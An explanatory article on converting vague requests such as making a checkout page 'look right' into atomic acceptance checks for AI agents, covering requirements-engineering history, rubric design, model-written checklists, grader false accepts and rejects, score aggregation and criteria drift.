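# Turning Vague Requests into Acceptance Checks for AI Agents

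## What an acceptance check is and why vague requests need one

An acceptance check is a stated requirement paired with a way to tell whether a piece of work meets it. Engineers have long used such checks to decide when a job is finished. A newer use is with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing software or researching a report. People give these agents work in ordinary language, which contains many conditions that no program can test as written.

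Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to make the checkout page "look right". The agent adjusts the spacing, enlarges a button and reports that it is done. Whether it is done depends on things the owner never mentioned. The owner didn't say whether the page should be right for a regular customer or for a first-time visitor who uses a screen reader, or whether to compare it with the designer's mock-up or the rest of the shop. The owner may have been looking at a laptop, while most buyers use phones. If there is a mock-up, somebody still has to decide whether a button two pixels out of place counts as a match. The agent may also have made room for the bigger button by cutting the line about returns, which the owner would never have agreed to.

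Requests that don't concern taste can leave just as much open. Aalto University's *Requirements, Tasks, and Specifications*, a course text on programming with AI, starts from the request "Make a tool that summarizes grades." The teacher who writes this knows where the grades are and what a valid one looks like, but the programmer doesn't. The repaired version specifies a command-line program that takes whole numbers from 0 to 100 and prints their count, minimum, maximum and average, or an error message and no summary if any value is invalid. The course's rule of thumb is that a specification is not ready if a tester cannot tell what the correct behaviour would be, as is the case with "look right".

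### Vague, ambiguous and underspecified requests

In everyday speech "ambiguous" covers almost any unclear request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates three things that the word runs together.

An expression is *ambiguous* when it has several distinct meanings. A client who wants a "lighter" web page could mean paler colours or a smaller download. An expression is *vague* when it has borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "tall", since there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall. "Loads fast" is vague in the same way. Everyone will agree that a tenth of a second is fast and a minute is not, but nobody can say exactly where between them fast ends. A request is *underspecified* when its meaning is clear but it lacks a needed detail. For example, "Sort the orders" leaves out whether to sort by date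 or by amount.

An ambiguous request needs a choice between meanings, a vague one needs a threshold, which will be partly arbitrary, and an underspecified one needs the missing detail. "Look right" is both vague and underspecified, so a threshold alone won't fix it. For example, a rule that every element must sit within two pixels of the mock-up is precise but doesn't specify which screen to measure.

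Most underspecified requests do no harm because the listener infers the missing details from the setting. As the encyclopedia points out, a diner who orders filet mignon doesn't need to say that it should be cooked, while a customer who uses the same words at a butcher's counter expects raw meat. Underspecified requests cause problems when the listener doesn't share the setting.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their requests. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research" agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. In 203 cases a researcher reworded the question after seeing an answer, and 176 of the final versions contained information that the first version lacked. In 45% of those 176 cases the missing information included the scope (a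 period, place or population), in 37% a precise technical term, and in 33% a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample is small, and it is hard to know how much of the added detail the researchers had in mind at the start, since they gave it only after seeing an answer.

### From a success condition to a check

Anthropic gives an example of fixing a vague criterion in *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a service that runs its Claude models as agents. For a CSV file (a table stored as plain text), it advises users to write "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" rather than "The data looks good", on the grounds that vague criteria produce noisy evaluations.

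"The data looks good" is a *success condition*, which is what the person who gives a task wants to be true when it is finished, however loosely worded. The sentence about the price column is a *criterion*, one stated requirement that a piece of work can meet or fail. A criterion becomes an *acceptance check* when someone adds the procedure and evidence for deciding whether the work meets it. Here a short script could open the file, look for a column headed "price" and try to read each entry as a number. The script would then be the *grader*, which is whoever or whatever applies the checks (other writers use judge, evaluator or verifier). The file is the *deliverable*, the thing the agent hands over. In other tasks, the deliverable might be a page, a program or a changed database record. The *rubric* is the full list of criteria for the task, with any weights or thresholds.

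Two strangers could apply the price criterion and get the same answer, which is an improvement. But a column in which every price is zero would also pass, because the criterion covers only a small part of what the requester meant by good data. Someone still has to decide what else to check, such as missing rows, mixed currencies or prices that disagree with the supplier's list.

The evidence a check uses matters as much as the wording of its criterion. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of an agent that ends its work with the message "Your flight has been booked". One check might look for that message, while another might query the airline's database for a reservation. Both test the same criterion, but if the booking failed silently, the first would pass and the second would fail.

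### Who decides, and how a check goes wrong

An *executable check* is one that a program decides by running a test, taking a measurement or comparing files. A *judged check* is one that a person or a model decides by reading or looking at the work. According to Anthropic's guide, code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to fail valid work that does not match the expected pattern. A model can handle open-ended work, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need comparison with human ones.

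Most real rubrics mix precise criteria with vague ones. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample rubric for a spreadsheet that values a company from its expected cash flows. One criterion is that all the figures are in a single Excel file, which a program can confirm. Another requires growth assumptions that are "explicitly stated and reasonable", but "reasonable" has as many borderline cases as "good", so the rubric keeps some of the vagueness it is meant to remove.

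A check that relies on a grader's judgment can still be specific. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a worked example for the same Anthropic service, describes one agent writing a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars and a second agent grading it. The brief had to cover demand charges, the fees a utility bills for peak power. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader told only to confirm this coverage can skim the brief, find a paragraph on the subject and approve it. Their rubric therefore required a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating cost. The grader sent back the first draft because it described demand charges as a major wildcard without giving a number.

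A check can be wrong in two ways. A *false accept* passes work that does not meet the requirement, and a *false reject* fails work that does. Anthropic's guide describes a false reject from Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for agents. One task didn't specify where to save a script, but its tests checked only one location, so an agent could write a perfect script and still fail. In another test, on booking a flight, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test marked it as a failure.

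Nowicki and Bhat consider a grader that is too lenient worse than one that is too strict, because strictness leads to an extra round of revision, while leniency ends the work with the bad version still in place. That is fair as long as the agent can find out what the check requires. Extra rounds won't reliably lead an agent to a file location that nobody has told it.

One way to look for both errors is to run the acceptance tests on programs already known to be correct or faulty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for *SWE-Clar*, a benchmark of 100 programming jobs. They used correct programs built in a different way to expose false rejects, and programs with a deliberate fault to expose false accepts. The tests gave the right verdict each time, but each faulty program broke only one chosen requirement, so the second result covers a small part of what could go wrong. For judged checks,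 Anthropic proposes a simpler standard, that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict.

### Where acceptance tests come from

Acceptance testing is older than software, and customers in other branches of engineering also test a system before they take delivery of it. The US General Services Administration defines it as formal testing that determines whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria and lets the customer decide whether to accept it. In software, the practice spread with Extreme Programming, a method built on short cycles and constant testing, which adopted automated tests in 1996, according to the Agile Alliance. Programmers first called them functional tests. According to the Agile Dictionary's *Acceptance Test*, Kent Beck proposed the present name in April 2000. Two years later, Ward Cunningham published Fit, a tool that expressed the tests as spreadsheet-like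 tables. The "definition of done" developed over the same period, from disagreement over what "done" meant. A developer who says a feature is done often means that the programming is done but testing and documentation are not, so colleagues learned to ask whether it was "DONE-done". According to the Agile Alliance's *Definition of Done*, by 2007 teams commonly displayed a written list of criteria that work had to meet before it counted as finished.

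Functions were easy to check this way. Given grades of 40, 70 and 90, the grade program should print an average of about 66.7. "Easy to use" specifies no input or output, and whether a program meets it depends on the user and the task. Textbooks still called for verifiable requirements. Old Dominion University's *Writing Requirements* says they should be written so that someone can verify them objectively. Bail (2008), in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, considers a requirement verifiable if one can make a valid argument, with enough objective evidence, that the system satisfies it.

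Requirements writers usually replaced vague qualities with measurable ones. In Clemson University's *Writing Good Requirements*, for example, an order clerk must be able to complete ten customer orders in less than two hours. Anyone with a clock can check that, but a clerk could meet the target and still detest the screen, so the target is only a proxy for ease of use. A NASA checklist also calls for maintainability in measurable terms, and for numerical limits it suggests considering the worst that could happen if the tolerance were doubled or tripled. The answer at least gives a reason for setting the limit where it is. But this method works on one requirement at a time, and Bail notes that a system's overall quality has to fall within the customer's range of acceptability, where trade-offs are normal. A list of separate thresholds doesn't show which one the customer would relax to meet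 another.

### Why agents make the problem sharper

A human colleague told to "make it look right" will usually ask a question or infer the answer from having worked on the shop's other pages. An agent can also ask, but how often it does varies widely. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions for running servers and deployments, found that DeepSeek-v4 asked the user in 1.7% of runs and Anthropic's Haiku in 44.5% when it ran inside the Claude Code tool.

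Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and gave both the full and stripped versions to three agents. Given a stripped question, the agents most often answered with no sign of having noticed that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Reports on the stripped questions covered less of what the full questions asked for, but citation accuracy did not drop significantly, so checking the citations would not have revealed the missing coverage.

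An agent may also work for hours between human messages. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on when coding agents should ask questions, warns that an agent may silently adopt one plausible reading of a request and build on it, so that a misreading takes more and more work to correct. The agent often decides for itself when to stop, too. Nowicki and Bhat observe that an agent grading its own work will report a pass whenever it believes it has passed, which is one reason some systems now keep an agent working until a separate grader passes the work.

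Li and colleagues measured how much missing information lowers an agent's success rate. They gave agents incomplete opening requests for real freelance jobs, each of which had paid the freelancer at least $4,000. A second model, which had the complete requirements, played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna produced software that passed every test on 6% of the jobs when it asked no questions, 49% when it questioned the client for as long as it chose, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The model and the jobs were the same throughout, so most of the failures in the first condition came from missing information.

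Those figures cover software that a program can test, because the researchers left out design jobs that were hard to evaluate objectively. Their simulated client could also answer every question about what it wanted. The shop owner may have no criteria yet, even in mind, and people disagree about where they should come from. One view is that the owner should work them out and write them down before the agent starts, so that both sides know what finished means. Another is that the criteria should emerge from grading real attempts, because people discover what they want by looking at results. The third is that quality belongs to the page as a whole, and that someone who knows good work when they see it will judge it better by looking at it than by using any list.

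## The case for writing the criteria before the work starts

People who want written criteria before an agent starts argue that the agent needs something to aim at. A shop owner who asks for legible text, a working pay button and the same typeface as the rest of the shop has already told the agent much of what to do. Gilb (2005) makes the same argument about engineering teams in *How to Quantify Quality*, saying that they have no precise way to tell failure from success without measurable targets.

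A list also helps when comparing several attempts. Suppose the owner asks three agents to redesign the page and judges each version by eye. The owner may judge the other two versions against a bold colour in the first, or may be tired by the third. With a list, the owner can still have a favourite but has to ask the same questions about all three.

Writing the criteria in advance also makes it harder to change them to fit a disappointing result. After waiting hours for a page, the owner may be tempted to decide that the missing line about returns never mattered. If the line is on the list, the owner can still accept the page without it, but only by openly dropping a requirement.

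Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fixed their criteria early for this reason in *DuMateBench*. They rebuilt 200 jobs, mostly writing, programming and office work, from user sessions on an agent platform called DuMate, and gave them to 20 combinations of agent and language model. A model drafted the rubrics from the instructions before any agent had produced anything, and human reviewers checked the drafts for clarity and coverage. Every combination was graded with the same rubrics, so nobody could adjust them to suit a particular output.

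DuMate, the research team's agent, ranked first with each of the four language models. Because the rubrics existed before DuMate's answers, the team can't have written them to fit those answers. The tasks may still have suited DuMate, since they all came from its users.

The benchmark also gives an idea of how much of the grading a program can do. It has 1,257 executable checks, and 93% of them test only whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains some required content. A model scores another 2,308 criteria from 0 to 4, such as whether a report suits its readers or a set of slides looks coherent. So even with everything fixed in advance, nearly two-thirds of the criteria depend on a grader's judgment.

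### Softgoals, scales and fit criteria

Requirements engineers work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it, so they had to deal with words like "secure" and "user-friendly" long before people used them in requests to agents. In 1992 John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed treating such qualities as *softgoals*, which are goals with no clear-cut test of success. On their account, a design can only "satisfice" a softgoal rather than strictly satisfy it, using the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough.

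*The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter from a later book on the method, shows how to break down a softgoal using the example of a credit card system that has to keep its accounts secure. (NFR stands for non-functional requirement, a demand on how well a system works rather than on what it does.) People may disagree about what "secure" means, so the developer splits it into integrity, confidentiality and availability, and then splits integrity into complete records and accurate records. Each split is an AND, which means the developer needs every part and treats the whole as achieved once all the parts are in place. Treating the whole as achieved is risky because if the developer forgets a part, the system can meet every listed goal and still be insecure.

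A developer can also split a softgoal by what it applies to, for example by separating gold accounts from regular ones. The owner of the checkout page can likewise split "look right" by quality, into legible, tidy and consistent, or by device, into right on a phone and right on a laptop. Most pages need some of each.

The developer marks some softgoals as priorities to keep a large diagram manageable. The chapter distinguishes *critical* goals, vital to the system's success, from *dominant* ones, which concern a large share of its workload. On the checkout page, the pay button is critical, and the phone layout is dominant because most buyers use phones. The developer also records which goals help or hurt one another. Developers don't have to finish the diagram in one pass, since the method lets them move up and down it as they learn more.

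Softgoals don't need numbers, but Tom Gilb, who spent many years developing a language for writing requirements, thinks they should have them. He claims that for any critical requirement "you can always find a useful way to quantify" what success would mean. For a term like "user-friendly", he advises listing 5 to 15 aspects and giving each one a *scale*, which defines what to measure and in what units. A *meter* is a practical way to take the measurement. The writer then marks levels on the scale, such as the current level, the level that counts as failure and the goal.

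His *Technoscopes* (2019) gives a short example. The scale is the average time a salesperson takes to write the daily activity report, which is currently 60 minutes, and a trainer measures it with a stopwatch. The goal for new salespeople is 30 minutes by the end of the year, and the goal for top salespeople is 15 minutes within three years. Each goal specifies a group and a date, because "30 minutes" alone would leave readers to guess whom it applied to. "Look right" had the same gap when the owner didn't say which screen or visitor it referred to.

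Gilb separates putting a number on a requirement from measuring it. A trip to the moon in nine picoseconds is a clear requirement, even though no one will ever measure such a trip. This distinction lets people agree on a level before they know how to test it. It also makes his claim easier to defend than it first appears, because he says only that everything can be given a number, not that it can be measured accurately. In one worked example on environmental friendliness, he labels some of the starting figures as intuitive guesses.

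At a conference in 2012, Gilb told an audience that he could quantify any variable quality of any system. When someone objected that he surely couldn't quantify music, he offered to do it in a short talk. A slide in *Quality Quantification for Quality Engineering* (Gilb, 2013) gives the Black Eyed Peas song "I Gotta Feeling" 8.9 out of 10. Such a number is easy to produce, but a client who has commissioned a song can use it as an acceptance check only after deciding that it measures what they want.

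A precise requirement can still be wrong, as one of Gilb's own examples shows. It measures the percentage of delivered goods, by value, that customers send back for repair or replacement. He sets the failure level at 40% or less and the goal at 50% or more. Read literally, this means the supplier succeeds when customers return at least half of what they bought. A human reader would probably notice what is presumably a slip, but a program that compared the return rate with the goal would not catch it.

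Two other methods help people tie each measurement to its purpose. The Volere template, by Suzanne and James Robertson, pairs each requirement with a *fit criterion*, a measurement for deciding whether a solution fits the requirement, and has a separate space for the reason behind the requirement. Victor Basili's Goal-Question-Metric approach starts with a goal, derives questions from it, and then chooses metrics that help answer them. If the goal is that first-time buyers can pay from a phone, one question is whether they can find the pay button without help, and a possible metric is the share of testers who find it within ten seconds. The number of colours on the page would be easier to count, but it wouldn't help answer any question derived from the goal.

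Checks also take time and effort to run. *Gilb's Trap* (2003) argues that measuring isn't always better than not measuring, because the effort can cancel the benefit. Niu and colleagues describe an example in which an agent, DuMate, had to make 20 slides and an inspection report. It generated the slides, then spent its remaining time checking them pixel by pixel for overflow, and reached the 30-minute limit before it had exported anything. Gilb advises specifying only what is worth the effort, though he prefers more detail when in doubt.

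### Breaking "look right" into checks

For the checkout page, the owner can begin by choosing a reference to compare it with and deciding who the page is for. Here the reference is a mock-up the owner has approved. The audience is mostly first-time buyers on phones, some of whom enlarge the text or use a screen reader.

The owner then lists the aspects of "looking right" that matter to these people, such as legible text, a layout that fits the screen, a match with the mock-up and the rest of the shop, working controls, and information that has to stay on the page.

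Most of these aspects are still too broad. "The text is legible on every screen" contains at least two requirements, since text can have strong contrast and still run off the edge of a phone. The owner keeps splitting until each criterion is *atomic*, meaning that it contains exactly one requirement. If one part of a criterion could fail while the rest passed, it needs to be split again. The owner stops when further splitting would only repeat the same requirement in different words.

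Each atomic criterion needs a method, a threshold and some evidence to keep. Without the evidence, a "fail" gives the agent little to work with and the owner no way to dispute the verdict. If no program can decide whether a criterion is met, the owner writes a narrow question for a grader. A named person decides whatever remains.

| Check | How to decide it | It passes if | Evidence to keep | Points |
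|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text contrast | A script compares text and background colours | The ratio is at least 4.5:1, or 3:1 for large text | List of ratios | 1 |
| Reflow | A browser opens the page at a width of 320 CSS pixels | All content and functions remain, with no sideways scrolling | Screenshot and scroll width | 1 |
| Overflow | A script opens the page at 375, 768 and 1,440 pixels | No text spills out of its box | Screenshots | 1 |
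| Match with mock-up | A program compares a screenshot with the mock-up, ignoring names and prices | No more than 1% of pixels differ | Image of the differences | 1 |
| Pay button | A script places a test order | The order appears in the shop's database | Order record | 2 |
| Discount code | A script enters a test code for 10% off | The total falls by 10% | Totals before and after | 1 |
| Returns line | A program searches the page for the approved sentence | The sentence is present and visible | Screenshot | 1 |
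| Obvious next step | A grader sees only a phone screenshot | The grader picks the pay button as the way to finish the purchase | The grader's answer | 1 |
| Same shop | A grader sees the page beside two others from the shop | The grader finds nothing that seems to belong to a different shop | Any element the grader names | 1 |
| Sign-off | The owner tries the page on a phone | The owner accepts it | Decision and reason | None |

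The contrast and reflow limits come from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. A CSS pixel is the unit web designers use for widths, and it may not correspond to one physical dot on the screen. The other thresholds are examples. An owner who cares a great deal about the mock-up might set the limit below 1% of pixels or compare the positions of the main elements instead.

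Running the checks on the mock-up before the agent starts is worthwhile because it can reveal conflicting requirements. If the designer used pale grey text on white, the page cannot both match the mock-up closely and meet the contrast limit. The owner would have to decide which requirement to relax. If that decision isn't made before the work starts, the agent will make it or keep trying and failing to meet both requirements.

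The pay button check looks for the order in the database because a page can display "Thank you for your order" even when no order was recorded. The two judged checks replace vaguer questions about whether the page is clear and consistent. They still depend on the grader, but the grader has to point to a button or name an odd element, which the owner can then examine.

### Having a model write the checklist

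A list like this takes time to write, and since 2024 researchers have developed ways for language models to write much of it. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes TICK, one of the early methods, in which a model turns an instruction into a checklist that models can then use to improve their own answers. *AutoChecklist* (2026) collects ten published methods in one software library. These methods mostly use yes-or-no questions, which avoid two known problems with model graders. A model that compares two answers side by side can favour one because of its position, and a model that gives marks on a scale depends on its own interpretation of a 3 or a 4.

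*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for grading summaries and conversations. People first choose the qualities to grade and split each into narrower ones. For example, they split a summary's fluency into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. The researchers left this step to people because models that did it alone mixed up separate qualities, such as coherence and fluency.

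They then write a starting question for each narrower quality, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" A model adds questions about related matters, such as whether any sentence is incomplete, and more detailed versions of the original, such as whether the names of people and places are spelled correctly. The model then removes questions that duplicate one another, stray from the quality, or would be answered "no" for better work. The final score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

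Filtering the questions is harder than it may seem. If the filter keeps both spelling questions, a summary loses two points for a misspelt name and one for any other misspelt word, even though nobody decided that names should matter twice as much.

Lee and colleagues tested the checklists with 12 models as graders. Compared with ratings on a scale, the checklists raised average agreement between models by 0.45, on a measure with a maximum of 1. Agreement with people improved less consistently. For summaries, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. For conversations, one medium-sized model's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47. The checklists therefore made the graders agree more with each other, which is useful if the aim is to treat every attempt the same way, but graders can agree and still be wrong.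 A later study, *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), also found that checklists do not always improve evaluation.

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also automates the splitting. A model starts from "overall response quality", breaks it into narrower criteria, and then breaks those down in turn, with at most three levels and 16 final criteria. The model rates each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, and the program multiplies the rating by 0.85 for every level of depth to decide which criterion to work on next. A criterion rated 5 at the second level (5 × 0.85² = 3.61) therefore comes before one rated 4 at the first (4 × 0.85 = 3.40).

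Each split follows the same AND rule as the credit card example. Every new criterion must be a necessary part of the old one, and together the new criteria must cover it. Each criterion must also be concrete, specific to the task, clear enough for different graders to read it the same way, and answerable with a yes or no from the response alone. A criterion that meets these tests but contains two requirements can stay in the tree as a branch, but not as a final criterion.

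The researchers illustrate the result with a school question that asks for the purpose of an article's author, the words that reveal it, and the article's connection to Chapter One and the Prologue of the book *Hidden Figures*. A rubric that a model wrote in one go put both connections into a single criterion, so an answer that covered only Chapter One would half meet it. The rubric also required complete sentences, which the question never mentioned. The recursive method gave each connection its own criterion and dropped the complete-sentence requirement. But two of its six criteria overlap. One requires details to support the Chapter One connection and the other requires evidence to support the connections in general, so an answer without evidence could lose points twice.

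The method does use some results to choose its criteria. Before it settles on a split, two grader models apply the candidate criteria to six sample answers, two meant to be strong, two middling and two weak. The program favors criteria that separate these answers and on which the two graders agree. The samples come from other models and are not used in the final evaluation, so the rubric is still fixed before anyone grades the real work.

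To test the rubrics, Qian and colleagues had a model use them to pick the better of two answers and compared its choices with human preferences. This grader did better with the recursive rubrics than with no rubric on all six sets of questions, by about 1 to 10 percentage points. With rubrics that a model wrote in one go from the question alone, it did worse than with no rubric on three of the six. On JudgeBench, for example, the grader was right 63.1% of the time without a rubric, 58.6% with the rubric written in one go and 64.3% with the recursive one. So a list written in advance can help, but not every list does, and how well models choose the criteria is a separate problem.

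The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the tests for admissible criteria, accuracy on a set called RM-Bench Chat fell from 64.3% to 50.4%, roughly chance. Without the sample answers, it fell to 58.1%. On another set, removing the sample answers made almost no difference. This is fairly good news for people who want to write criteria first, because careful wording helped more than seeing sample answers. But the sample answers helped on three of the four sets, and the researchers found that they couldn't tell from a criterion's wording alone how well it would separate good answers from bad ones.

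### From ten verdicts to one decision

The checks on the checkout page produce nine separate verdicts before the owner looks at it. If all nine must pass, a single failure sends the page back. Niu and colleagues use this rule, counting a task as complete only when it passes every executable check. The rule is simple and prevents a strength in one place from hiding a fault in another. But every check can also fail good work. If each of the nine did so 5% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless page would pass only 63% of the time (0.95⁹).

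A more forgiving rule gives each check a weight and adds up the points:

S = Σwᵢcᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of check i, and cᵢ is 1 if the page passes that check and 0 if it fails. S is the share of the available points that the page earns, and the owner accepts the page if S reaches a threshold. CheckEval's score is S with equal weights.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8. The table gives the pay button 2 points and each of the other scored checks 1 point, for a total of 10. If the agent delivers a page that meets every other check but has a broken pay button, the page earns 8 points out of 10. S is then exactly 0.8, so the page passes even though the shop can't take any money.

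Raising the threshold to 0.85 would reject the page with the dead pay button, but it would also reject a page with two trivial faults, because both score 0.8. The owner could instead give the pay button check more weight. With a threshold of 0.8, however, a single failure rejects the page only if that check carries more than 20% of the total weight. At most four checks can carry that much, since five would add up to more than 100%. An owner with five essential requirements therefore cannot enforce them all with weights alone.

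Qian and colleagues found that the choice of weights made little difference to their results. Across four ways of combining the same verdicts, accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 73.2% with one grader and between 71.3% and 73.3% with another. But this accuracy measures how often the method picked the better of two answers, averaged over many pairs, while someone deciding whether to publish a checkout page needs to know whether that particular page has a fatal fault. The method is also inconsistent, because it splits criteria on the assumption that every part is necessary but then adds up the final criteria with weights, which lets a good result on one part make up for failure on another.

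The mixed score in DuMateBench has a similar gap. Niu and colleagues calculate it as F = 0.3P + 0.7J, where P is the share of executable checks that the work passes and J is the score from the judged rubric. Suppose a report fails one of its six executable checks because the agent left out a required table, but the grader still gives it a J of 0.9. F is then 0.88, which looks like a good result for a job that isn't finished. The researchers avoid being misled because they also report P and J separately.

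For acceptance, it is safer to make some checks compulsory and score only the rest. The owner might require the pay button, contrast, reflow and returns line to pass. The other five checks are worth a point each, and a threshold of 0.8 lets the page fail one of them. Under this rule, the dead pay button sends the page back, while a slight mismatch with the mock-up alone does not. The discount code check could be optional for a shop that rarely offers discounts, but it would need to be compulsory for one that has just emailed a code to all its customers.

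The owner should make these choices before seeing the page, as with the criteria, because once the page has failed a check, it is very easy to decide that the check was optional. The owner's sign-off is not counted in the points total, because no number of points should override the person who asked for the work. If the owner rejects a page that has passed everything else, the recorded reason can become a criterion for the next job. The reason may also be something the owner only came to want after seeing the page. This is an example of criteria drift, in which people's criteria change as they grade actual results.

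## The case for letting criteria emerge from seeing results

An owner can write a careful list of checks and still reject a page that passes all of them. Few people would think to require the delivery date above the payment form until they saw a draft with the date at the bottom. People who want criteria to emerge from results think this is the normal case, so they think a rubric shouldn't be finished before the first attempt. They would have the owner look at some drafts, decide which ones are bad, and use the reasons to write the list.

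Wen and colleagues did something similar when they reworded their questions, but watching people's criteria change while they grade would be stronger evidence.

### The EvalGen study

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents EvalGen, a tool for developers whose software sends a language model the same prompt with many different inputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for a model grader. While the candidates run, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the developer's marks. Developers can also choose to grade at least five outputs before they see any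 criteria.

At the end, EvalGen reports how well the whole set of checks matches the developer. *Coverage* (C) is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails. The *false failure rate* (F) is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails, which makes it the rate of false rejects. The tool combines them into one figure:

Alignment = 2C(1 − F) / (C + (1 − F))

Alignment is low if either coverage or F is poor. A set of checks that failed every output would have perfect coverage, but F would be 1 and alignment would be zero. However, the developer gives only one verdict on each output, so a check gets credit for failing a bad output even if it does so for the wrong reason. Four of the nine people who later tried the tool asked to grade each criterion separately.

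Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that writes its criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set also failed 39% of the good descriptions. On 84 records of medical calls, the two systems tied, and each missed two-thirds of the bad outputs. The researchers had picked EvalGen's criteria themselves, so the comparison is evidence for letting a person choose the criteria, but it doesn't help much in deciding when that person should choose them.

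The user study is more relevant to that question. The researchers recruited nine people through Twitter, all of whom had built products with language models. They gave each participant a prompt that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick up to three well-known entities from a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build checks for the prompt's output on 100 tweets while thinking aloud. Six asked for suggested criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two started by grading.

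Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began with the rule that every entity must be a proper noun and marked any output that broke it as bad. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to relax the rule to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Participants understood another rule, against hashtags, in two ways. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the tool to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, code that looked for the hash sign, and its results matched only the second person's verdicts. The first had worked out what they meant only after grading several outputs. A third participant, puzzling over the same rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

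Shankar and colleagues conclude that some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person has seen. If the model had returned only proper nouns, nobody would have needed to choose between "all" and "most". They therefore doubt that grading for longer would settle the criteria, and they compare graders to courts, which keep getting cases that the existing rules don't quite fit. They also expect people to revisit their criteria whenever the outputs change, such as when a new model replaces the old one.

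Shankar and colleagues claim in their preprint that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people working on one short task can't establish that, and this one contains some evidence for the other side. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the criteria GPT-4 suggested, and one of them deleted a few suggestions and found that the rest covered everything they wanted. But grading led the same person to rethink a rule about hashtags, and at the end they rated how well the checks matched their own judgments at 1 out of 7. The list had seemed complete, but it left open how to treat cases the participant hadn't yet seen.

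Both participants who graded outputs first were glad they had, and one said they found rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had started with the criteria thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. Teachers similarly update their marking schemes as they notice common errors, and the education researcher Royce Sadler doubts that any criteria fixed in advance can fully capture a marker's judgment.

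### Whether criteria settle down

Two years later, some of the same researchers watched 12 practitioners use a language model to score records such as essays and job applications (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Keeping Score?*). The practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually as they looked at the scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete.

The team then built Attune, a tool that takes its criteria from the records. A model compares pairs of records and gives reasons for preferring one to the other. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria and chooses scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible. The user can then correct a score, edit a rule or add a criterion.

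Eight specialists in fields such as healthcare and law tried it. They added or deleted a few criteria at the start and rarely went back to them. Most of their later changes were to the scores and scoring rules. This suggests that a list of criteria drawn from real examples may settle fairly quickly, even while people are still working out how to apply it. The specialists had only 35 to 40 minutes, though, so criteria could still drift over a longer project.

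Chopra and colleagues also ran a test in which written rules did better than examples. On 86 simulated patient records, Attune matched the clinicians' score 60% of the time with no feedback, 63% with one example for each score, and 86% with rules taken from the dataset's written guidelines. Written rules also beat examples on essays (58% to 43%) and on product searches (62% to 57%). One example per score is very little to learn from, but the result makes sense because someone had already decided how to rank those patients and written it down. The shop owner has no such guidelines for "look right".

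Looking at results can also miss criteria, because a comparison reveals only differences. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune finds only qualities that the records exhibit. If every draft of the checkout page left out the line about returns, comparing the drafts would not reveal the omission.

Seeing results can also distract people. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) studied criteria from experts, lay users and language models. When people reviewed outputs and wrote new criteria, some of the themes in their earlier criteria became less common. The paper suggests that the concrete outputs may have narrowed people's focus, and it questions how much of the change was genuine drift rather than a reaction to those particular outputs. For example, an owner who has just seen three drafts with ugly buttons may write several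 criteria about buttons and forget to include any about screen readers.

### Leaving stories vague on purpose

Agile software teams, which build a product in short cycles, also put off writing detailed criteria, mainly to avoid wasted work. They record each piece of planned work as a *user story*, a sentence or two about something a user wants to do. In its guide *Acceptance Criteria* (updated August 2026), the agile training company Mountain Goat Software explains that stories are "deliberately vague" when first written. The team may later change or drop the work, which would waste any time spent on the details. Too much early detail can also keep the team from finding a better solution.

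In the guide's example, a story for a conference app starts as one sentence saying that attendees can save sessions to a personal agenda. As the team gets closer to building the feature, it adds criteria, such as a warning when two saved sessions clash. If a story is too large, the team splits it into smaller ones. Mountain Goat Software warns against treating the criteria as "a contract written before the team learns anything".

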